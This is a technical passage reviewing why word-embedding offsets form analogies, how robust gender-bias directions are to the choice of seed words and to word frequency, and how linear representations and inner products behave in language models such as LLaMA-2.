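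The thought experiment shows that a test of similarity within groups can't detect the pairing, but the pairing may still affect what the learning method produces. If *Dane* and *Frenchman* exchanged vectors, skip-gram would predict *Copenhagen* near *Frenchman* and fit the text less well. Since *Dane* and *Danish* both appear near words like *Copenhagen*, they should end up closer together than *Dane* and *French*. If a gap also separates the two groups, this closeness makes the true offsets more parallel than the shuffled ones. The scores of .851 for inflectional pairs and .679 for derivational pairs are also hard to attribute to chance, since shuffled pairs score .500.

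### When would offsets be exactly equal?

A more precise answer to Schluter starts from the probabilities of the surrounding words. GloVe's developers conjectured that king:queen and man:woman have the same offset if every word w in the vocabulary satisfies

p(w | queen) / p(w | king) = p(w | woman) / p(w | man)

Here p(w | queen) is the probability of finding w near *queen*. If *her* is ten times as common near *queen* as near *king*, it should also be ten times as common near *woman* as near *man*. If *crown* is equally common near *king* and *queen*, it should be equally common near *man* and *woman*, even if it is much rarer near those two words.

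Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, prove this for an idealised form of skip-gram. Their proof uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(x, w) = log [p(x, w) / (p(x) p(w))]

Skip-gram learns a word vector and a context vector for each word. In the idealised case, the dot product of x's word vector and w's context vector equals PMI(x, w) minus a constant. The dot product of the offset *queen* − *king* with w's context vector is then log [p(w | queen) / p(w | king)]. If p(w | woman) / p(w | man) equals p(w | queen) / p(w | king) for every w, the offsets *woman* − *man* and *queen* − *king* have the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors also span the whole space, the two offsets are identical.

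Ethayarajh and colleagues also derive a condition from how often the words of the pairs occur with one another. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI as

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

In the idealised case, with some further assumptions, the squared distance between two words falls in a straight line as their csPMI rises. Their theorem states that all the pairs in a relation have the same offset if and only if three conditions hold:

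- All the pairs have the same csPMI, which makes their offsets equally long.
- For any two pairs, the first words have the same csPMI with each other as the second words do. *France* is then as far from *China* as *Paris* is from *Beijing*.
- The four words of any two pairs lie in one plane.

These conditions are necessary for identical offsets but, as stated, not quite sufficient. The two-country example meets the geometric versions of all three. Both true offsets have length √104, the two countries are 2 apart, as are the two capitals, and all four points lie in a plane. But the offsets are (10, −2) and (10, 2), which cross like the diagonals of a rectangle. The condition on probability ratios rules out this case, which equal distances allow.

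The evidence from real text is mixed. Across 14 relations in the Google set, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more between pairs, with a correlation of −0.70. Common capitals had a csPMI variance of 0.345 and an accuracy of 95.4%, while currencies had a variance of 4.008 and an accuracy of 9.2%. But a country and its currency occurred together a median of 19 times in Wikipedia, compared with about 3,400 times for common capitals. Rare pairs have less reliable csPMI values and less accurately fitted vectors, so rarity could cause both the high variance and the low accuracy. Accuracy was also measured with the standard test, which depends on closeness as well as direction.

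A more direct check compared csPMI with squared distance in randomly chosen word pairs. The correlation was in the predicted direction, but its magnitude was only 0.50, so csPMI accounted for about a quarter of the variance in squared distance, compared with all of it in the idealised case.

### Objections to these explanations

Louis Fournier and Ewan Dunbar, in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, object that the theorem rests on strong assumptions. They think the four words of an analogy are unlikely to lie in a plane, because real offsets are far from parallel. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply to such concerns that the analogy test doesn't require exact equality, since the right word only has to be the nearest one. This reasonably explains why the test succeeds, but the theorem still describes offsets with a cosine of 1, and the average cosine for inflectional relations in word2vec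 is about .3.

Fournier and Dunbar mainly target another theory, which Allen and Hospedales (2019) present in *Analogies Explained*. It derives analogies from paraphrases, meaning sets of words with the same distribution of surrounding words. On this account, king − man + woman is close to *queen* because the words around *king* and *woman* together are distributed like those around *man* and *queen* together. The offsets differ to the extent that this paraphrase is inexact or the words in each set depend statistically on one another.

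To test whether paraphrase explains the analogies, Fournier and Dunbar counted words in 100 million characters of Wikipedia text. Only 16% of the two-word sets needed for the BATS analogies occurred together within a five-word window. For those sets, the researchers ranked about 100 million possible two-word sets by how closely their surroundings matched those of the original set. If paraphrase explained the analogies, the predicted set should have ranked near the top, but for most relations its median rank was in the millions.

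Such counts are very sparse, and a larger corpus might give better ranks. Allen and Hospedales also restrict their theory to windows wide enough for the relevant words to occur together. But Fournier and Dunbar trained word2vec on the same text with the same five-word window, and its BATS scores were at the expected level. The embedding therefore produced analogies even though most of the combinations the paraphrase account relies on never occurred in its training windows.

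Fournier and Dunbar also warn that a theory that explains high 3CosAdd scores may mostly explain how words cluster or how close the words in a pair are, and only to a small extent why the pairs' offsets are parallel.

### Attributes that act independently

The condition on probability ratios leaves open why the ratios should match in the first place. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose that each word has a list of attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or masculine, and that each attribute affects the surrounding words independently of the others. In their model, two words i and j occur together with the probability

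P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × (one factor for each attribute)

In the simplest version, the factor is 1 + s if both words have the same value for that attribute and 1 − s if they have different values, where s is the strength of the attribute. *King* and *queen* differ only in gender. Replacing *king* with *queen* therefore multiplies the probability of each surrounding word by a ratio that depends only on gender, and replacing *man* with *woman* multiplies it by the same ratio. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with a separate term for each attribute. If an embedding fitted to these logarithms has enough dimensions, it gives all pairs that differ in the same attribute the same offset.

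Korchinski and colleagues work out the smallest case, with royalty and gender as the only attributes. If royalty has a strength of 0.64 and gender a strength of 0.25, their formulas give *man* (2, −1.6, −1), *woman* (2, −1.6, 1), *king* (2, 1.6, −1) and *queen* (2, 1.6, 1). The offsets from *man* to *woman* and from *king* to *queen* are both (0, 0, 2). A two-dimensional embedding loses the last entry, so *king* and *queen* have the same vector. Adding dimensions makes the attributes appear one at a time, starting with the strongest.

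This answers Schluter directly. In the model, *Dane* and *Danish* share whatever is Danish about their contexts but differ in whether they name a person or a language. The shared attribute puts them in corresponding positions within their groups, and the differing attribute produces the gap between the groups. Offsets would then be perfectly parallel for true pairs but not for shuffled ones.

The model also accounts for a finding that is hard to explain with csPMI. In earlier experiments, analogies still held after researchers removed the sentences containing both words of a pair from the training text. Without those sentences, the pair's csPMI has no finite value. In the model, these co-occurrences make up a tiny part of the table of word counts. With d attributes, there are 2^d words and about 2^(2d) table entries, but only 2^d entries are for pairs that differ in one given attribute. The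 remaining entries, which record how *king* and *queen* occur with all other words, are enough to preserve the offsets.

Korchinski and colleagues repeated the removal on Wikipedia counts, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and found only a small loss of accuracy. Their simulated analogies also held when they added random noise and removed 85% of the words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) presents a related theory that treats geometric structure in embeddings as a collective effect of many words. Experiments show that this structure withstands substantial changes to the co-occurrence counts.

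*Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (Ri, 2023) examines the learning method rather than the statistics of language. A simple method that contrasts words that occur together with words that don't produced parallel offsets and did about as well as popular embeddings on analogy benchmarks. This suggests that parallel offsets don't depend on the finer details of word2vec or GloVe. But benchmark scores don't separate the effect of how words are paired from the effects of clusters and closeness between words.

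The same reservation applies to the experiments with Wikipedia counts. Korchinski and colleagues measure how often the target is the nearest word to the computed point, but they don't compare true offsets with shuffled ones. They also acknowledge that their model greatly simplifies real language, in which a word like *bank* has several meanings, each with its own contexts, and some attributes depend on others.

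Independence is probably a better approximation for some relations than for others. Changing *accept* to *accepts* alters the grammar of the surrounding words much as changing *run* to *runs* does. The match between *Australia*/*Canberra* and *France*/*Paris* is looser, because text about Paris covers fashion, art and tourism as well as government. That would fit the higher pairing consistency of inflectional relations (.851, compared with .559 for encyclopedic ones).

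## How much does the direction depend on which word pairs define it?

The offset from *man* to *woman* reflects more than gender. *Man* can also mean any human being, and it is more common than *woman*. A direction estimated from this pair alone includes these differences too. Averaging over many pairs should cancel the differences that vary from pair to pair, and we can calculate how quickly they cancel as pairs are added.

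### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose we draw N pairs independently from all the pairs a relation could contain, and scale their offsets to length 1. Let u be the mean of the scaled offsets over the whole relation. We want to estimate the direction of u. Let r be the mean cosine between the offsets of two different pairs.

1. Two independent draws have an average dot product of u · u, or |u|². Since the offsets have length 1, this is also r, so |u| = √r.
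2. Each offset has an average dot product of √r with the direction of u, and so does the average of N offsets.
3. The squared length of that average is typically (1 + (N − 1)r)/N, by the same sum that gave the offsets' mean cosine with their own average.
4. Dividing the result of step 2 by the square root of step 3 gives the cosine:

cosine with the underlying direction ≈ √(Nr / (1 + (N − 1)r))

The result is approximate because it uses the average's typical length instead of its actual length. Psychologists use the square of this expression to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions. Here, the square is the expected cosine between the averages of two separate sets of N pairs.

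The table applies the formula to the mean cosines that Fournier and colleagues measured in word2vec:

| Offsets | r | 1 pair | 10 pairs | 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | .295 | .54 | .90 | .98 |
| Encyclopedic | .198 | .44 | .84 | .96 |
| Encyclopedic, shuffled | .170 | .41 | .82 | .95 |
| Lexicographic | .031 | .18 | .49 | .78 |

For encyclopedic relations, a single pair's offset is typically about 64 degrees from the underlying direction. Averaging the offsets of ten pairs reduces the angle to 32 degrees, and averaging fifty reduces it to 16. This fits Mikolov and colleagues' finding that accuracy rose when they averaged ten example offsets.

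Adding pairs improves the estimate of the direction, but it doesn't make the individual pairs' offsets align more closely with that direction. Even if we knew the encyclopedic direction exactly, a new pair's offset would have an average cosine of only √.198, or .44, with it.

A direction can also be stable without encoding the relation. Fifty shuffled pairs give a cosine of .95, almost the same as fifty true pairs, because the difference between the two classes of words is enough to determine a direction.

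The assumption of independent draws often fails in practice. For example, the pairs *she*:*he*, *her*:*his* and *herself*:*himself* in a gender list are all pronouns and probably share much besides gender. In the earlier example of a relation with two perpendicular groups, suppose the offset cosine within each group is 0.6 and we draw 25 pairs from one group. Their average offset has a cosine of 0.99 with that group's direction but only 0.70 with the direction of the whole relation. We could not detect this problem from the sample alone, because the 25 offsets are similar to one another.

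### Ten base pairs for gender

Many measures of gender bias rely on a direction from a single "base pair" such as *she*:*he*. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested what happens when another pair replaces it. They used the Google News word2vec vectors, 320 names of professions, and the ten gender pairs from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*

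They compared four measures, two of which give identical scores when there is only one base pair:

- Direct Bias and Word Association: w · (she − he), with every word vector scaled to length 1.
- RIPA (Relational Inner Product Association): w · (she − he) / |she − he|, without scaling the word vectors first.
- The Neighbourhood Bias Metric: the share of female-leaning words minus the share of male-leaning words among the 100 gender-neutral words closest to w. The base pair decides which way each neighbour leans.

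A positive score means the profession w leans female, and a negative score means it leans male. Zhang and colleagues used kappa to measure how well the ten base pairs agreed on this sign, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.45 for the first two measures, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for the neighbourhood metric. With RIPA, *surgeon* leaned male for *she*:*he* but female for *woman*:*man*. Only about a quarter of the professions kept the same sign across all ten pairs, and fewer than 15% did with the neighbourhood metric.

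Signs change easily when scores are near zero, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at the size of the changes. Changing the base pair moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation in between 66% and 71% of cases. They estimated the standard deviation from about 48,000 common words. This threshold is fairly low. For Direct Bias, it is 0.053, equivalent to a change of about 0.06 in the cosine between the profession and the *she*–*he* offset.

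The angles between the offsets make the disagreement unsurprising. The ten offsets had a mean cosine of 0.5, far above what Zhang and colleagues found for random words (mean 0.00, standard deviation 0.09). But a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. If word vectors were spread evenly around two such directions, a third of them would lean female on one and male on the other, and kappa would be 0.33. The kappas of 0.42 and 0.45 are only slightly better. Zhang and colleagues also found that base pairs with more similar offsets agreed more often on the professions.

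The choice of word pairs matters mainly when a single pair defines the direction. If r is 0.5, the averaging formula gives a cosine with the underlying direction of .71 for one pair and .95 for the average of ten independent pairs. Two separate averages of ten pairs would have a cosine of about .91 with each other. By the same geometry, switching between them would change the sign of about one word in seven, compared with one in three for single pairs. When Zhang and colleagues switched between *man*:*woman* and *king*:*queen*, 91 of the 320 professions changed sign. RIPA's developers had given this substitution as an example of a harmless one, and had expected RIPA to be robust even with one pair.

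No base pair was best for every purpose. Zhang and colleagues compared the signs with the sex denoted by 26 animal names, such as *hen* and *rooster*, and with an established psychological inventory's classification of 58 character-trait words as stereotypically feminine or masculine. The table gives the results for Direct Bias. The number of correct animal names was calculated from the published kappa values, given that half of the names denote females.

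| Base pair | Animal names correct (of 26) | Kappa for traits | Kappa with its capitalised form (professions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| she:he | 20 | .35 | .65 |
| woman:man | 20 | .07 | .56 |
| girl:boy | 20 | −.08 | .49 |
| gal:guy | 19 | .39 | .03 |
| mother:father | 16 | .45 | .40 |
| female:male | 14 | .01 | .38 |

*Mother*:*father* does best on traits but gets four fewer animal names right than *she*:*he*. Its offset may include stereotypes about parents, which would help with words like *compassionate* but not with *rooster*. The last column compares each pair with its capitalized form, such as *she*:*he* with *She*:*He*. Capitalization doesn't change a pair's gender, but *gal*:*guy* and *Gal*:*Guy* agree barely better than chance, perhaps because *Gal* and *Guy* are also first names.

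Zhang and colleagues also compared singular and plural professions, using 230 words. With *she*:*he*, *surgeon* leaned male and *surgeons* leaned female on Direct Bias. The direction is the same for both forms because the base pair is the same, but the two words lie on opposite sides of the boundary between female and male. Across the base pairs, the mean kappa between singular and plural ranged from 0.46 to 0.56, depending on the measure.

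An extreme test uses an example pair unrelated to the question. Zhang and colleagues took 550 word pairs from the Google set, leaving out the family terms, and asked "man is to x as woman is to what?" The standard test still returned the expected partner for 22% of the pairs overall and 76% of the plurals, such as *apples* for *apple*. The offset between *man* and *woman* is short because their cosine is 0.77, and Linzen found that a plural is often the nearest permitted word to its singular anyway.

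### Seed words

Many studies of bias use lists of seed words instead of a single base pair. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 such lists from 18 widely cited papers and found that the reasons for choosing the words were often unclear. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work.

One study tested whether the choice of words matters by using a hypothetical research question: do reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history books and biographies? It trained skip-gram vectors on each set of reviews and measured how close six published lists of female words were to an average of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews but widely varying results in the history and biography reviews, so the apparent difference between the genres depended on the list. One list contained *baker*, *nanny* and *socialite*, which describe stereotypes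 about women rather than gender itself.

Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well a direction separates the two lists that define it. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the difference between the lists' mean vectors, then took the gap between the lists' average ranks and scaled it from 0 to 1. They called the result coherence:

| First list | Second list | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| executive, management, professional… | home, parents, children… | 0.933 |
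| sister, mother, aunt… | brother, father, uncle… | 0.909 |
| countrywoman, sororal, witches… | countryman, fraternal, wizards… | 0.375 |
| harris, robinson, howard… (Black surnames) | harris, nelson, robinson… (White surnames) | 0.050 |

The surname lists fail because they overlap, and the third pair of lists contains unusual words. The two middle rows are both meant to define gender, but the direction from one separates its own seed words far better than the direction from the other does.

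High coherence doesn't show that two lists are meaningfully related. Antoniak and Mimno also generated lists automatically, each made up of a random word and its four nearest neighbours. A list of distances (*mile*, *yards*, *feet*) paired with a list of words like *example* and *explanation* had a coherence that rounds to 1.000. Any two compact, well-separated groups of words define a direction that divides them. Across the generated pairs, the more similar the two lists were, the smaller the share of variation the main direction tended to explain (correlation −0.67).

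### When the pairs don't share one relation

Word pairs listed under a clear label may not share a single relation that an offset could represent. *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain* (Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier, 2017) identifies three assumptions behind the usual tests.

They call the first the single-answer assumption. If *flu* goes with *nausea*, then *fever* could go with *cough* or *light-headedness*, but the test can return only one word. And the offsets from *fever* to these two symptoms can't both equal the offset from *flu* to *nausea*. So a relation in which each word has many partners must have scattered offsets, however well the embedding represents it.

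The same-relationship assumption is that the words in each pair are related in the same way, and in no other way that matters. Newman-Griffis and colleagues give the example brother:sister :: husband:wife, where both pairs contrast male with female, but the first pair are siblings and the second are married. This is less of a problem for offsets than it looks, because *brother* and *sister* both refer to siblings, and subtracting one vector from the other should remove most of that shared meaning. Differences other than gender between the two words are a bigger problem, as with *guy*, which people also use for mixed groups, and *gal*, which they don't.

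An informative example must also narrow down the answer. In one medical database, the pairs socks:stockings and Finns:Finnish language both carry a label that means "related in some way". A narrower label can still be too vague. Apricot:stone pairs a whole with its part, but it doesn't indicate whether the answer for *trumpet* should be *mouthpiece*, *valves* or *slide*.

Newman-Griffis and colleagues built a test set of 25 biomedical relations with these problems in mind. They kept only relations with at least 50 one-to-one pairs, then removed those they judged uninformative. The five embeddings they tested still averaged 10% to 12% accuracy. Choosing clearer relations therefore wasn't enough to make the vector arithmetic work, at least for medical terms, many of which consist of several words.

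They also tried averaging over all the correct partners of the example's first word. Accuracy rose in some relations but fell sharply in two others. With GloVe, it dropped from 49% to 25% for one and from 62% to 40% for the other. But they counted an average of 1.0 correct answers per question in those two relations, so at most about one question in twenty had extra partners to average, and the falls must have another cause. Two of the relations that improved averaged 2.0 and 10.4 correct answers per question. The results are therefore more favourable to averaging than they first appear. Still, this kind of averaging can't do what the formula is meant to do, because every offset in the average starts from the same word, so that word's peculiarities never cancel out.

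### When word frequency supplies the direction

Averaging also does not cancel differences that run the same way in most pairs. For example, *happiness* is probably rarer than *happy*, and *recreate* rarer than *create*. If the second word is usually rarer and an embedding places rare and common words in different regions, the offsets will share a direction that reflects rarity as well as the relation. Other differences can have the same effect. Antoniak and Mimno cite work by Sedoc and Ungar in which names and pronouns produced different directions, and a direction intended to represent gender sometimes represented age.

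Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, tested how word frequency affects offsets. They trained GloVe on a billion words of English and computed the cosines between the offsets of ten gender pairs. They then doubled the sentences containing *boy* and trained GloVe again. The length of the *boy*–*girl* offset changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man*–*woman*, and its cosines with the other gender offsets changed more than the cosines among those other offsets. Changing the frequency of *daughter* had a similar effect. Retraining alone can move vectors slightly, so the changes for *boy*–*girl* should be compared with the smaller changes in the other pairs. The experiment covers only two words, but it shows that a word's frequency can change the direction of its pair's offset even when the word's typical contexts stay the same.

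A second approach removes the contexts altogether. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) randomly shuffled the words of English Wikipedia, so each word kept its frequency but lost its meaning. They trained skip-gram and GloVe on five shuffled versions and scored each word by its mean cosine with eight female words minus its mean cosine with eight male words. For vectors of length 1, this score is the word's dot product with the female average minus the male average, so it measures position along a gender direction.

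Shuffled text contains no gender information, but the scores still depended on word frequency. Common words leaned male in both embeddings, strongly so for words that occurred about 10,000 times or more. In GloVe, rare words leaned female. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the direction reflects the different frequencies of the seed words, since *he* occurs 11.8 million times in their Wikipedia text and *she* 3.5 million times. A measure based directly on co-occurrence counts didn't depend clearly on frequency, although it leaned slightly male at all frequencies.

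In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) varied the frequency of one seed word in ordinary text by deleting random sentences containing *he* until it occurred about a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times. The frequency of *she* hardly changed. They scored more than 4,000 words by their cosine with *she* minus their cosine with *he*. In GloVe, common words moved towards the more common pronoun and rare words towards the rarer one. When *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*. Skip-gram was less sensitive, with a clear effect only for very common words. The seed pairs *african*:*european* and *rich*:*poor* gave similar results, so the problem isn't specific to gender.

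Comparing true pairs with shuffled pairs doesn't fully rule out word frequency as an explanation for pairing consistency. Shuffling leaves the average difference in frequency unchanged, so the comparison can show that the average difference alone isn't responsible. But frequently mentioned countries tend to have frequently mentioned capitals, so the difference in frequency varies less across true pairs than across shuffled ones. This could make the true offsets more parallel even if the embedding represented only frequency.

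Matched pairs would separate the two explanations. The simplest design uses only pairs whose words are about equally common, as Valentini and colleagues recommend for seed words. A stronger design compares two lists for the same relation, one in which the second word is rarer and one in which it is more common by the same factor. As a rough model, write each list's average offset as

relation step + rarity step, when the second word is rarer

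relation step − rarity step, when the second word is more common

Suppose two lists of word pairs share a relation, but the second word is rarer than the first in one list and more common in the other. If the offsets reflect only the relation, the two lists' average offsets point the same way and have a cosine of 1. If they reflect only rarity, the averages point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. If each offset combines both effects, and the rarity part is perpendicular to the relation part and half as long, the cosine is 0.6, and averaging the two lists removes the rarity part. Real frequency effects may not be this regular, but the sign and size of the cosine would still be informative.

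Gender words can help separate the effect of gender from that of word frequency. In the Wikipedia counts of Valentini and colleagues, *woman* is rarer than *man* and *daughter* is rarer than *son*, but *female* is more common than *male* and *girl* is slightly more common than *boy*. Relations without such exceptions need a different control, such as random pairs with the more common word first, which would show how parallel offsets become from rarity alone. Fournier and colleagues didn't order their random pairs this way, so their mean of .000 doesn't rule out an effect of rarity.

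## Do the same problems arise in language models?

In word2vec or GloVe, *king* and *queen* have one vector each, so there is only one offset between them. A language model such as GPT-2 or LLaMA-2 has many vectors for the same word, and the offsets of different word pairs may be parallel in one set of vectors but not in another.

### One word, many vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give the example of *princess*, which LLaMA-2 splits into "prin" and "cess". The model has no single vector for *princess*, so a test on single tokens has to leave the word out. Tokens that occur in several words are harder to avoid. The French word *est* is one token, but the same token also occurs in *estuary* and *estrange*, so its vector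 reflects more than the French word.

A language model has an input vector for each token, which it starts from when the token occurs in a text, and an output vector, which helps determine how likely the model is to produce that token next. Some models, such as Gemma-2B, use the same vector for both. At each layer, the model also computes an internal vector for every token in the text. This vector depends on the context, so *bank* has a different one in a sentence about rivers than in a sentence about money.

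As an early case, Fournier and colleagues tested the fixed token vectors of BERT and GPT-2. The table gives their pairing consistency, which is .5 if true pairs have no more parallel offsets than shuffled ones:

| Embedding | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tokens | .821 | .632 | .569 | .517 |
| GPT-2 tokens | .651 | .732 | .513 | .508 |

BERT's scores are close to word2vec's. GPT-2 does better than word2vec on derivational relations but scores barely above chance on encyclopedic ones. The offsets between its token vectors therefore contain almost no sign of which capital belongs to which country. But these vectors are only the model's starting point, and later layers can add information they lack.

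### Counterfactual pairs in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues studied the output vectors of LLaMA-2, a 2023 model with 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 dimensions. An offset between two output vectors has a precise meaning. Let h be the internal vector that the model has computed by the end of a text x, and let v be a token's output vector. The probability that the model produces the token next is proportional to exp(h · v), so

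log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = h · (v_queen − v_king)

The offset from *king* to *queen* thus determines how the model's preference between the two words changes with the text.

Park and colleagues define a concept by its counterfactual pairs, which are outputs that differ only in that concept. For male⇒female, these include man:woman and king:queen. By their definition, the output vectors represent a concept linearly if the offsets of all its pairs point in exactly the same direction. They expect real offsets to align only approximately.

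They tested 27 concepts, mostly with pairs from BATS, and used only words that are single tokens in LLaMA-2. This left between 4 pairs (for pronouns and possessives, such as he:his) and 63 (for plurals). For each concept, the test works as follows:

1. Leave out one pair and average the offsets of the others to estimate the concept's direction.
2. Measure how far the offset of the left-out pair extends along that direction.
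3. Repeat this for every pair, and compare the results with the offsets of 100,000 random pairs.

For 26 of the 27 concepts, the offsets of true pairs extended much further along the concept's direction than the offsets of random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs like bus:seats. Each tested pair was left out when calculating the direction, so it couldn't inflate its own score.

However, a comparison with random pairs can't rule out class separation. By Fournier and colleagues' figures for word2vec's encyclopedic relations, the mean cosine between the left-out pair's offset and the estimated direction would be about .43 for true pairs and .39 for shuffled ones. Random pairs would give zero, so shuffled pairs would pass the test almost as easily as true ones. The results for LLaMA-2 could likewise come largely from countries being in one region and capitals in another. Comparing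 the left-out pair Austria:Vienna with mismatches such as Austria:Paris would test this, but Park and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

Two further experiments used these directions to predict and change the model's output. The French⇒Spanish direction distinguished French Wikipedia texts from Spanish ones, while the male⇒female direction did not. Park and colleagues then derived a vector from the male⇒female direction and added it to the model's internal vector for "Long live the". As they added more of it, *queen* replaced *king* as the most likely next word. In other contexts where *king* should come next, the same change raised the probability of *queen* relative to *king* but had little effect on the probability of capitalized *King* relative to *king*.

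These experiments show that the average difference affects the output in a specific way, which an analogy score can't show. But they don't test the pairing either. Park and colleagues average the offsets before scaling the result to length 1, so shuffling the second words among the pairs would have given the same direction, and therefore the same predictions and changes.

This matters for country⇒capital, where we want to find more than the difference between the two classes. It doesn't matter much for some other concepts, such as whether a word is French or Spanish, where that difference may be all we want to find.

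Counterfactual pairs also limit which concepts we can study. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no specific token pairs and that one pair can correspond to several concepts. Lee and colleagues note that the method doesn't extend naturally to a feature such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no obvious opposite. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) extends the approach to multi-token words, but it still combines the differences between counterfactual pairs, so shuffled pairs are still necessary.

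### Why the cosine depends on the coordinates

Even a comparison with shuffled pairs depends on how we measure angles, and a language model's output probabilities don't determine those angles. Park and colleagues show this by changing the coordinates of the vectors. If we multiply every output vector v by an invertible matrix A and every internal vector h by the inverse of A's transpose, the dot products h · v and the probabilities stay the same, but the angles between output vectors can change.

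For example, suppose two word pairs have the offsets (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Now multiply the first entry of every output vector by 3 and divide the first entry of every internal vector by 3. The offsets become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises from 0 to .8. If h was (6, 2), it becomes (2, 2), and its dot products with the two offsets are still 8 and 4.

If 50 offsets are linearly independent, we can choose A to make them all perpendicular or all almost parallel without changing any output probability. Offset concentration could therefore be close to 0 in one version of a model and close to 1 in another version of the same model. Pairing consistency compares cosines, so it also depends on the coordinates.

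Exactly parallel offsets do stay parallel under any such change, and we can check for them without computing an angle. If the offsets of king:queen and man:woman are parallel, the log of P(queen)/P(king) must be a fixed multiple of the log of P(woman)/P(man) in every text. The difficulty arises with offsets that are only roughly parallel, as nearly all real ones are.

The same problem affects older embeddings. Skip-gram's predictions depend on dot products between word vectors and context vectors, so we could apply the same kind of transformation to the two sets without changing the predictions. The cosines measured in word2vec therefore describe those particular vectors, but they reflect both the word statistics and which of many equivalent solutions the training happened to reach.

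Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about linear representation should specify which changes of coordinates leave it true. A constant offset meets a stricter requirement than a cosine, because it stays constant under any invertible linear change. They also show that the permissible changes depend on where in the model the vectors come from. Attention compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by their dot products, so we can transform the two in ways that cancel out, without changing what the model computes. Ordinary cosines between query vectors or between key vectors are therefore not properties of the model's function. This particular change doesn't affect the residual stream, the running internal vector to which each layer adds its results, so it doesn't undermine cosines measured there.

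### An inner product for language models

Park and colleagues propose choosing coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently have perpendicular directions. Language and gender can vary independently, since *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations, so English⇒French and male⇒female should be perpendicular. English⇒French and English⇒Russian don't have to be, because a word can't be changed from English to both French and Russian at once.

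An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles, of which the ordinary dot product is one example. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it makes all independently variable concepts perpendicular. To estimate one, they assume that knowing one such concept's value for a random word tells us almost nothing about the other's. The version they use for two offsets p and q is

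⟨p, q⟩ = p · (C⁻¹ q)

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. This measures each direction relative to how widely the vocabulary is spread along it.

If we change the coordinates and recompute C, the inner product of any two offsets stays the same, which removes the ambiguity in the cosine. But this inner product is only one convention among many. Requiring independent concepts to be perpendicular leaves as many free choices as the space has dimensions, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for making those choices.

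The choice of inner product can matter much more in one model than in another. In LLaMA-2, the ordinary dot product worked fairly well, making most independent concepts nearly perpendicular. Park and colleagues suggest that the initial vectors or the training process may favour coordinates where this happens. The causal inner product still improved some cases. For example, the direction from frequent to infrequent words was no longer strongly aligned with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product reflected the relations between concepts, but the ordinary dot product didn't.

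However, perpendicular directions are weak evidence, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular too. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically within about .016 of zero. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* objects that the orthogonality Park and colleagues reported occurs practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't.

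Pairs of concepts that aren't perpendicular are more informative, but class separation can explain some of these too. Park and colleagues found that English⇒French is strongly aligned, in one direction or the other, with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish but nearly perpendicular to German⇒Spanish. Suppose the average vectors for the four languages are all equally far apart. The French average minus the English average then has a cosine of −.5 with the German average minus the French average, because the French average appears in both with opposite signs. Its cosine with the Spanish average minus the German average is 0. The pattern therefore appears even if we ignore which words are translations of each other.

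Later work still uses this inner product. For instance, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on it to put context vectors and output vectors in the same space. The choice of coordinates therefore also affects results that don't involve word analogies.

### Analogy arithmetic on internal vectors

A change of coordinates can also make analogy arithmetic work much better. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested the internal vectors of Llama-2-7b in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. They got each word's vector by putting a fixed phrase before the word, as in "She travelled to Athens", and taking the vector at the word's last token. This method handles words of several tokens and helps settle which meaning applies. Without a phrase, accuracy on currencies was much lower, perhaps because a word like *real* isn't clearly a currency on its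 own.

They then multiplied the vectors by a matrix built from the weights of 80 attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens. Earlier work had found that these heads copy the meanings of words rather than their exact tokens. This raised the accuracy of arithmetic such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing from 47% to 80%. A second matrix, built from heads that copy exact tokens, worked better for changes of spelling such as *code* to *coding*.

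Feucht and colleagues found that both matrices have full rank, so neither discards any dimension completely. The improvement must come from giving some directions more weight than others. When they kept only the 256 strongest of the matrix's 4,096 dimensions, accuracy did not fall. A low score on the original vectors doesn't show that the relation is absent, since much of the distance between two internal vectors may be unrelated to that relation.

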